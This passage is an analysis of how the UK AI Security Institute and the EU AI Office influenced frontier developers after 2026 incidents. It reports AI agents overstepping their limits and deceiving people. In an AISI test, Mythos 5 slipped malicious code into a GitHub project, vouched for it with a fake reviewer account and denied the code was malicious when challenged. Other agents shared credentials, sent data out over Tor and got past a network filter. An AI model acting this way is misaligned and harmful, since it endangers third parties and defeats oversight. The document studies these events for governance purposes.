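Accounts differ on how many companies received questions. In October Virkkunen said that about ten had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, and that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies (TVN24). Mondaq and Nemko Digital both give more than 30 for the copyright letters alone. Some reports may have mistaken the combined total of about 30 for the copyright figure. Virkkunen's figures are rounded, but she is in a better position to know.

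The safety letters did not go to every leading developer. According to Nemko Digital, Virkkunen said the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them in the preceding months. Companies that talk to the Commission early can apparently avoid a formal demand, which gives other developers a reason to do the same.

### From general questions to specific ones

By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Euronews also raised doubts, which the Commission disputes, about whether the AI Act covers models being tested.

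According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further, specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November, a few days earlier. This is the firmest date for such questions, because she was speaking on the record about something her staff had just done. Bloomberg's sources put the Commission's approach in October, and the Office may have written in both months.

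The Office asked how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, and which models were involved. KultureGeek reports that it also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. By 6 November, more than three months after Anthropic's disclosure, the Office still needed to ask how many incidents there had been, which may seem odd for a regulator with a duty to receive incident reports.

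Virkkunen said that the companies had filed reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because developers did not always know what their agents were doing. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Her answer doesn't rule out missing reports, and the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file one about the May incident. Compulsory reporting only works for incidents that a company has noticed, and Anthropic found its three by reviewing old records.

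The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, 18 days after it sent its detailed questions. It has since said only that it is assessing them. It has announced no evaluation, order, binding commitment or fine over the incidents, although the formal proceedings it was reportedly preparing could start in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

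Proceedings in either month would fall within the first six months of enforcement, which end on 2 February 2027. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to use its powers with resolve, told Soares that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years".

On the public record, the Office has obtained information from two developers that they had not supplied voluntarily. This meets the three checks for crediting a change to an outside body reasonably well, because the Office asked first, the Commission confirms that the replies were to its requests, and nobody else could have made the companies answer the Commission. But obtaining information ranks near the bottom of the scale of leverage, and outsiders can't see how much of it was new. It's also unclear whether other developers faced similar questions, since Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon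 that she knew of incidents at other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have received the November questions.

### AISI's four days on the live internet

AISI could not require any developer to explain an escape. The public record does not show what OpenAI and Anthropic told AISI about their incidents, or whether they told it before the public found out. Its director, Henry de Zoete, later wrote to an MP that AISI was in "daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic (ITPro), so it may well have learned of the incidents early. AISI's main public contribution concerned an accident in its own laboratory.

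From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks to compare a new network with an existing one. It left open internet access on so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would, and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI reported that in ten of the runs, agents took 19 unrequested actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

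In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It had mistaken two unconnected software developers for targets because of chance matches in keywords and web addresses, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent hid the malicious code inside an apparent bug fix and used a second fake account, posing as an independent reviewer, to vouch for it. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent denied it and swapped in a new variant, claiming to correct a mistake. A human maintainer rejected the change.

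In another run, an agent left its account details in a public place so that other agents attempting the same challenge could use them, and some did. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went wrong, compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an agent that picks up another's fake accounts is more likely to misbehave, so the nine runs may not be independent signs of the same tendency, which makes these rates harder to interpret.

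AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs it had misconfigured the task, so the agent had reason to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models, and it had not revisited its decision on internet access as models improved. In other runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

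AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when data started leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The alert came from general network security monitoring, not from anything designed to watch the test. Staff contained the problem within about an hour. Narayan told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly", which is true measured from the alert, but the behaviour had started up to three days earlier.

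AISI told GitHub, contacted others affected, and published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. That was much faster than anything the AI Office did about the incidents, but AISI was reporting on its own test and already had the logs.

### What AISI changed afterwards

By its own account, AISI changed its procedures. In August it promised finer controls on network traffic, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and a rule that staff must justify giving a model internet access. Internet access had been the default on its cyber ranges. AISI also added checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It searched old tests for similar behaviour and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews reported on the incident.

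On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Later that month, AISI (2026) described its work on isolation and monitoring since the incident as extensive. No outsider has yet published a check of these claims. AISI asked METR for an independent review, but the two were still working out its scope in August.

AISI's researchers also investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model into simulated copies of the original test. As in July, it often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and justified this belief badly. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators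 to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning shows it suspects a test. This makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a finding because the test was artificial.

Arghire (2026) reported on 26 October, in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, that Anthropic had done its own analysis of the same behaviour and called it severe. This is perhaps the clearest case of AISI's influence in the episode. AISI found the behaviour, Anthropic says AISI's test prompted its analysis, and no other event would have led the company to study those particular runs. The result was again information, but this time it is public. Neither analysis shows that Anthropic repaired the model.

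OpenAI's disclosure about the website is harder to credit to AISI. Mint reports that OpenAI made the disclosure in a blog post that also addressed AISI's findings, so AISI's openness may have prompted it. But Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents at the same testing firm, Irregular, only days before AISI published, and OpenAI would probably have had to say something once Irregular's errors were public.

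The incidents also changed what the British government asked of AISI. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department would develop ways to respond to and contain AI agent incidents (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). On the same day AISI published its non-binding view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

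### Whether Anthropic's halt covered AISI

AISI's tests of Mythos 5 almost certainly did not breach Anthropic's halt on outside cyber tests, which began on 23 July, two days before AISI's runs. CNA reports that the halt applied to pre-release models, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. On a strict reading, the halt could still have covered AISI's version, which had its filters off and was never on sale. But Anthropic publicly thanked AISI for its "leadership on this incident", which would be odd if AISI had ignored the halt.

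The halt probably covered AISI's testing of unreleased models, because AISI is an outside evaluator and there is no public sign of an exemption. The halt lasted several weeks, and Anthropic announced that testing had resumed on 31 August, the day before it launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The halt is a weak explanation for AISI's exclusion, because American testers got the model before release.

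### The developers' own pauses

Developers also stopped work or held back models at least seven times between July and November 2026. These case histories show the order of events and the companies' stated reasons, but not what the companies would have done otherwise, so they are better at ruling out a cause than at establishing one. If a company acted before AISI or the AI Office did, that body's action can't explain the company's decision unless the company expected it.

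| Decision | Date | Reason given | AISI's part | AI Office's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests of pre-release models | 23 July | Its own three incidents | None: its incident came later | None: it had no powers yet |
| Anthropic pauses high-risk training environments | August | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Possibly some | Not credited |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Announced 18 August | Controls for its latest models | Not credited | First letters came later |
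| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra in stages | From 3 September | Its own cyber threshold | Tested it; not credited | Not credited |
| OpenAI pauses tool use by its most capable models | By 25 September | An agent got past a network filter | Not credited | Not credited |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Model strayed from its authorised scope | Found the same fault in GPT-6 Astra; not credited | Not credited |
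| Anthropic delays its latest model by six weeks | 30 November | Safeguards not ready | Not credited | Not credited |

For several weeks, Anthropic stopped the riskiest tasks in its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Some were still on hold at the end of August, until staff could review them or a better detector was ready (*Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026)). The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA. Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed, so the accidents seem to have changed its mind.

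AISI might deserve a small share of the credit. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discusses AISI's incident alongside its own three and promises an in-depth analysis of all four. But Anthropic's three incidents were break-ins at real organisations, which would surely have been enough to make it tighten its training. At most, AISI's incident confirmed that the problem went beyond one contractor's mistake.

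The same announcement also shows a developer influencing its evaluators. Anthropic asked outside evaluators to keep models off the internet by default, check the set-up before each test, specify which actions are allowed and monitor the model as it works, according to Diario TI. The request covers anyone who tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, which normally includes AISI. AISI had announced similar changes four weeks earlier, so it probably had few objections. But because AISI works by consent, it has to accept or negotiate a developer's conditions, whereas the Commission can set its own when it evaluates a model.

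OpenAI's August pause began too early for the AI Office's letters to have caused it. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The Commission's new powers were 16 days old when Axios reported the pause, and fear of them might have contributed a little. The letters don't seem to have slowed OpenAI, since it restarted the large run four days after the first ones went out. OpenAI said it was concerned about the safety of its own models after the Hugging Face incident.

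OpenAI's own rules also help explain the staged release of GPT-6 Astra. The company judged that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in those rules, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. AISI's pre-release tests may have supported that decision, but OpenAI doesn't credit them in its safety overview.

Reports disagree about what triggered the September pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's own report, traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Both accounts attribute the pause to agents' behaviour, which OpenAI disclosed itself, and neither names AISI or the AI Office as a factor.

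On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The same day, AISI published its finding that the earlier GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulations. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it could have warned OpenAI privately weeks before either story came out.

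Given the order of events, AISI could therefore have influenced the decision, and the fault is of the same kind. But news reports attribute the decision to OpenAI's internal tests, which would be enough to explain it. AISI may never have seen GPT-6.1, since the White House had reportedly just asked OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute. If OpenAI admitted that AISI's results led it to look for the fault, this would be the strongest case of leverage for either body, because the company lost a release.

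On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the public release of the model, six days after the Commission received the company's replies about the incidents and two days after the call from Burnham. The timing is consistent with a response to either body, and a company facing a possible investigation has an interest in looking careful. But Amodei wrote, according to CyberScoop, that the model was more likely to be misused or to take unauthorised actions without matching safeguards, and that Anthropic had found its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company is also limiting its own employees' use of the model, which a firm acting mainly to impress a foreign regulator would have less reason to do.

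Amodei also hoped the example would push rival developers towards similar restraint, and suggested that Congress could empower an American federal centre to decide when a pause is warranted. He named three outside evaluators working inside Anthropic: METR, SecureBio and Accenture. He left open a longer delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", when the Commission may open its case against the company.

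## Arguments and expert testimony on expertise versus legal power

No developer has credited AISI or the AI Office with any of its pauses or cancelled releases in 2026, so people have to argue about whether expertise or legal power influences companies more.

### Why a company might tell more to a body without powers

One argument for expertise is that a company risks less by being open with AISI than with the AI Office. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, finds that its half-finished model is good at designing toxins. If Halden shows the model to AISI, it gets a detailed report and perhaps help fixing the problem. If it shows the model to the AI Office, it may also be giving the Office evidence for a fine. A company that reasons this way will show AISI more, and sooner. The argument also assumes that a regulator unable to run its own tests has to judge a company by the company's own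 account.

In September 2026, AISI's director, De Zoete, wrote to MPs to explain why the institute had missed Mythos 5.1. He said its "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, Mint reports.

Developers seem to give AISI more access to their models and the AI Office more information about their methods. AISI gets models early, but its researchers don't receive information about how companies train and create them, according to The New York Times. Under the EU code of practice, signatories describe to the AI Office the techniques they plan to use over the next six months. Fear of punishment may not fully explain this difference, because AISI can do a lot more with a model than the Office can so far.

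Aviation offers a precedent for separating the collection of safety information from enforcement. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary because the FAA could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before passing on the lessons, and the FAA normally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. Pilots and others have since filed more than a million reports. The comparison with AI is imperfect because there are many pilots but only four or five companies that readers would suspect if a report described an escaped frontier model, so they could guess the company even without its name.

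The usual reply is that a body dependent on developers' goodwill may soften its findings or lose its access. AISI lost access in September, but at the White House's request and, as far as anyone knows, not because a developer took offence. Softening is harder to detect. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* names no companies, but the institute named OpenAI when it published the results of the supply-chain simulation. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, which is decent evidence that AISI can be blunt and keep its access. The argument for expertise would be in doubt if a developer cut AISI off soon after an unflattering publication without a government asking it to.

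The premise about competence could fail too. Regulators in other fields often catch companies through documents, such as an email in which a manager overrules the firm's engineers. The AI Office might likewise catch a developer in a false statement by comparing the developer's answers with the company's internal records, without running any tests.

### Penalties in the background

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the classic argument for combining persuasion with punishment. It describes a regulator's options as a pyramid, with advice and persuasion, the most used, at the base. Above them come warnings, then penalties, and at the top the power to put a company out of business. The regulator starts at the base, because punishing a firm that is willing to cooperate makes it resentful, and moves up only if the firm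 resists. Ayres and Braithwaite call the ideal regulator a "benign big gun", because they argue that persuasion works when the firm knows the regulator can impose harsher measures.

On this account, AISI works at the base of the enforcement pyramid and has no stronger measures to escalate to, while the AI Office has most of the levels, from structured dialogue to a ban from the EU market.

Simple arithmetic shows why the upper levels might matter, though it leaves out the sense of duty that Ayres and Braithwaite also think motivates companies. Let *c* be the cost to Halden of repairing a fault and *b* the benefit of the repair to Halden itself, such as avoiding embarrassment. Let *d* be the chance that the AI Office discovers the fault, *s* the chance that it then imposes a fine, and *F* the size of the fine. Halden makes the repair if

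*c* < *b* + *d* × *s* × *F*

Suppose the repair is worth €1 million to Halden and the maximum fine is €60 million.

| Situation | *d* | *s* | Expected fine | Most that Halden would spend on the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator with powers | – | – | €0 | €1 million |
| Able and willing regulator | 50% | 20% | €6 million | €7 million |
| Able but politically cautious | 50% | 5% | €1.5 million | €2.5 million |
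| Willing but short of experts | 10% | 20% | €1.2 million | €2.2 million |

Halden makes a €200,000 repair in every row, but makes a €5 million repair only if the regulator is both able to find the fault and willing to fine. AISI can increase *b* by showing Halden a fault it didn't know about, which is probably why developers fix the jailbreaks AISI reports even though no law requires them to. Because the chances *d* and *s* are multiplied, a regulator with excellent testers but no intention of fining anyone adds nothing to what Halden would spend. A threat to exclude Halden from the market can work even if it is much less likely to be carried out than a fine. If Halden stood to lose €400 million in sales, a 2% chance of exclusion would add €8 million to what it would spend.

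Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic often can't use it, and that companies know this. The AI Act has intermediate steps, so this part of the problem is manageable.

The political objection is more serious. An unnamed EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology (The New Indian Express). Developers can read that too, and it lowers their estimate of *s*. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wrote that requests for information are a necessary first step but "not enough to enforce the AI Act" (Soares).

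Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that regulators take the easy step of listing in advance the measures they could require. These could include cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has dealt with the safety problems. Companies would then know what to expect at the next level of the enforcement pyramid.

The theory would look wrong for AI if the Commission fined one developer for a clear breach and other developers with the same fault did not correct it. It would also look wrong if developers delayed models and gave up revenue about as often at AISI's request as at the Commission's.

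### Rules that travel with the market

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, offers a different reason to expect much from the EU. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she argues that companies often follow EU rules worldwide because doing so is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe. She gives five conditions for this: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, a regulated target that can't easily move elsewhere (such as consumers), and production that is impractical to split by region.

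In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the proposed AI Act would spread beyond the EU, most probably among large American technology companies selling "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for uses such as screening job applicants. They wrote before the EU had settled its rules for general-purpose models, so their conclusion applies only loosely to those models.

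The EU's influence on frontier models outside Europe depends largely on whether a company can split its production. A developer trains one model for the whole world, so it can't easily secure that model against theft, or test it for hacking skills, for Europeans alone. But it can set release dates, features and filters country by country, as Meta and OpenAI did when they kept products out of the EU. Bradford's argument therefore suggests that the EU's duties on security and testing would change how developers treat a model everywhere, while its power to restrict a model might change only what Europeans can buy. If so, people in the UK may get some benefit from the AI Office without Parliament passing a law.

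The condition that the regulator be capable is the doubtful one, because the Office has so few specialists. Bradford's mechanism also assumes that a company is free to adopt the strictest rule it faces, but Anthropic was not free to do so when the US government made it cut off foreign users in June 2026.

Evidence that a developer ran fuller safety tests only on the version it sold in the EU would count against Bradford's account. OpenAI's arrangement for its Irish board to oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes" is a small step toward separate treatment for the EU, but it concerns supervision rather than engineering work.

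### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Commission has already enforced a similar law against many American companies. Since August 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It fined none of them in the first year. Christoph argues that the early cases still mattered, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. He gives no example of a platform that changed course for this reason.

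In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos, and said it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. That August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the whole EU. The case took 105 days and ended without a fine. No other explanation fits TikTok's actions nearly as well as the Commission's intervention, so the case is much clearer evidence of leverage than anything on the public record about frontier AI.

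The case against X went more slowly. The Commission announced the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, in December 2025, almost two years after it opened proceedings. At that pace, a case opened against Anthropic or OpenAI in January 2027 would reach a fine around the end of 2028, and the companies would probably have replaced the models involved several times by then. If the DSA is a guide, the AI Office will get more from an early, specific threat than from the fine at the end.

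So far the Office is slightly behind the DSA's timetable. The Commission opened its case against X 115 days after the DSA's duties took effect. Counting from 2 August 2026, the same interval ended on 25 November, and by early December the Commission had not publicly opened proceedings against any model provider. The delay is short, and Christoph points out that the DSA team had more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

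American pressure didn't stop the Commission from fining X. Washington had attacked the DSA as censorship for months, and later in December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on four campaigners and Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the law. Still, the public can see only the cases that the Commission opened despite the pressure, not any that it quietly dropped.

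The DSA precedent may also overstate the AI Office's leverage, because Washington has more to bargain with over AI. Europeans would have lost a social network if X had left, but if the US government withheld the best models, European companies and security agencies would lose tools they may need to defend against attackers with similar ones. The precedent would lose most of its value if the Commission opened a case against a model developer and then closed it after a trade threat without a binding commitment from the company.

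### What each body could supply to the other

If detection and willingness to punish multiply, as they do in the arithmetic above, the two bodies should be more effective together. AISI knows how to draw out a model's abilities and how much computing power a fair test takes, and the Commission can make a company answer questions about those tests.

Some of this exchange needs no agreement. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's testing software. The AI Office's contractors could use it too.

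The formal channels between the two sides are fairly limited. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members also include the United States, Japan and South Korea. Christoph says the network is developing shared approaches to test methods and documentation. British and EU leaders also met in Brussels on 20 November 2026 and reaffirmed their Strategic Partnership, according to the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026). They agreed to launch a Digital Partnership in areas that "could cover" AI security and safety, as quoted in techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, but this wording doesn't commit either side to anything on AI. techUK, a trade body that had long lobbied for the partnership, says both sides intend to launch it early in 2027.

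Sharing confidential results would be harder. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities" of countries outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement. AISI might not qualify, because it isn't a regulator.

Passing information from AISI to the Office is more awkward, because developers would have less reason to show AISI anything if they believed its findings would reach a body that could fine them. AISI would then lose the advantage of having no powers. A similar problem may already exist, because the Office has asked developers what they do with outside evaluators' recommendations, which would include AISI's. There is no sign yet that this has deterred companies, and OpenAI has let AISI test at least one new model since the Office sent its questions.

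Cooperation between AISI and the Office is therefore safest when it concerns methods. AISI could train the Office's staff, or advise them on how long a hacking test should run, without mentioning any company. If the Office then began to catch the kind of weak tests it had previously accepted, AISI's expertise would have gained some legal force.

### What the witnesses have at stake

Most of the testimony comes from people with a position to defend, including ministers, officials and chief executives. IT Pro's *Reports* (August 2026) covers the British AI minister's views on compulsory testing. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* summarises Dario Amodei's proposals for legislation.

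| Witness | Position | View | Interest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brando Benifei | Member of the European Parliament | The AI Office's staffing is nowhere near enough, and it needs operational independence | Led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act | The New Indian Express |
| Thomas Regnier | Commission spokesman | The rules are "fully fit for purpose" | Speaks for the enforcer | The New Indian Express |
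| Harshvardhan Pandit | Academic researcher | The Office needs far more people and technical expertise | No obvious stake | The New Indian Express |
| Kanishka Narayan | British AI minister | Britain would consider compulsory testing before release if needed | Defends a voluntary system | IT Pro |
| Rishi Sunak | Former Prime Minister | Companies can't "mark their own homework" | Founded AISI; took advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 | The New York Times |
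| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Laws should cover audits, independent evaluators and the pace of development | Rules would bind his rivals too | IBTimes UK |

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve the most weight. The EU official who admitted that Brussels might hesitate was undermining the Commission's own threat, so the admission is more believable than Regnier's assurance, although nobody can check what the official knew. Amodei's support for independent evaluators is harder to interpret, because Anthropic would have to submit to them but already works with three and would probably find such a law easier to meet than most competitors.

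Benifei's complaint about staffing is credible because the Commission plans to hire more people. But he negotiated the AI Act, so he has a reason to blame its enforcement rather than its text.

People who have left the companies speak more freely, but mostly about the dangers of AI. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC that he expected a "large, large number of hacking incidents" in 2027, IBTimes UK reports. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that even staff at AI companies feel powerless to control the pace of change. If they are right, some outside pressure is needed, but neither claim helps to choose between a laboratory and a regulator.

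These are all individual opinions that reporters and committees sought out, so counting them would be a poor substitute for a survey of specialists with a known sample.

### Giving AISI legal powers

In October 2026 British journalists were asking whether AISI was enough. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether it was still "fit for purpose" and described it as treading a delicate path amid growing calls for regulation, but credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. *AI oversight*, a column in the Indian newspaper Mint, argued instead that Britain had already built the watchdog American technology leaders say they want.

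Two parliamentary committees want more than the government has offered. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified gaps including the lack of statutory powers for model access, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop". Seven of its 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party, so party rivalry doesn't explain the criticism.

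Narayan told Reuters in August that the government would consider regulation if it seemed the right tool, but that public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism". He also called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique", something it shared only with the United States. The White House's request to hold new models back from AISI, reported seven weeks later, weakened his case for the voluntary system, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for a law. Even if AISI had had a legal right to test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would still have faced a contrary request from its own government, and a British threat to close its market would carry less weight than an EU one.

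Another objection is that companies would no longer trust AISI enough to be open with it if it had legal powers. The government could try to avoid this by giving the powers to a separate regulator that AISI would advise on technical matters, much as the FAA and NASA divide the work. Britain already has a partial model in its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which can demand information and fine companies. The office told Reuters that it regularly engages with OpenAI and Anthropic and was monitoring the hacking incidents, but it covers only personal data. Developers would also wonder what information an AI regulator and AISI shared with each other, since both would belong to the same state.

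Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access and to support British firms that check AI systems, partly by setting the requirements those firms must meet before they can evaluate models for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing bodies, would then approve the firms. If government buyers required such checks, a developer that wanted their contracts would have a commercial reason to submit to tests AISI had helped design. They concede that this would go beyond AISI's current remit and need a political decision, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. The leverage would also be limited, since a developer could decline the contracts.

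Burnham has chosen an international version of the same idea. AISI will publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, and he wants leaders to agree a compact on AI in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Countries that adopted AISI's standards could enforce them under their own laws, even if Britain had none. The obvious obstacle is Trump, who dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in September (Business Standard).

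### A more independent AI Office

Benifei wants the Office to have political backing and operational independence, which can conflict. Officials who answer to commissioners can expect the commissioners to defend them when Washington retaliates, but the same commissioners also negotiate over trade and may prefer to delay a case. A more independent office could open the case anyway, but might then lack political support.

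A modest version would need no new law. The Commission could let the Office's staff open proceedings without political approval, publish the reasons when it declines to act on a scientific panel alert, and separate the enforcement units from those that promote AI. Those steps would make it harder to drop a case quietly, though a future Commission could reverse them.

Full independence for the AI Office would require a separate agency and an amended AI Act, because the Act gives the Commission the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. EU case law also limits how much discretion the Commission can hand to an agency, so lawmakers would have to define the agency's powers narrowly or leave the final decision on fines to the Commission's political leadership. The change could take years, and companies under investigation would have a reason to wait for the new agency.

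Some European politicians would rather reduce the dependence that makes Brussels hesitate. Benifei calls for Europe to build its own chips, cloud services and a publicly funded AI research centre modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, and to work more closely with middle powers such as Canada. The unnamed EU official also saw European technology as a way to gain influence over AI safety. Developing this technology would take far longer than hiring 40 people, and it would help only if European models became good enough for customers to do without American ones.
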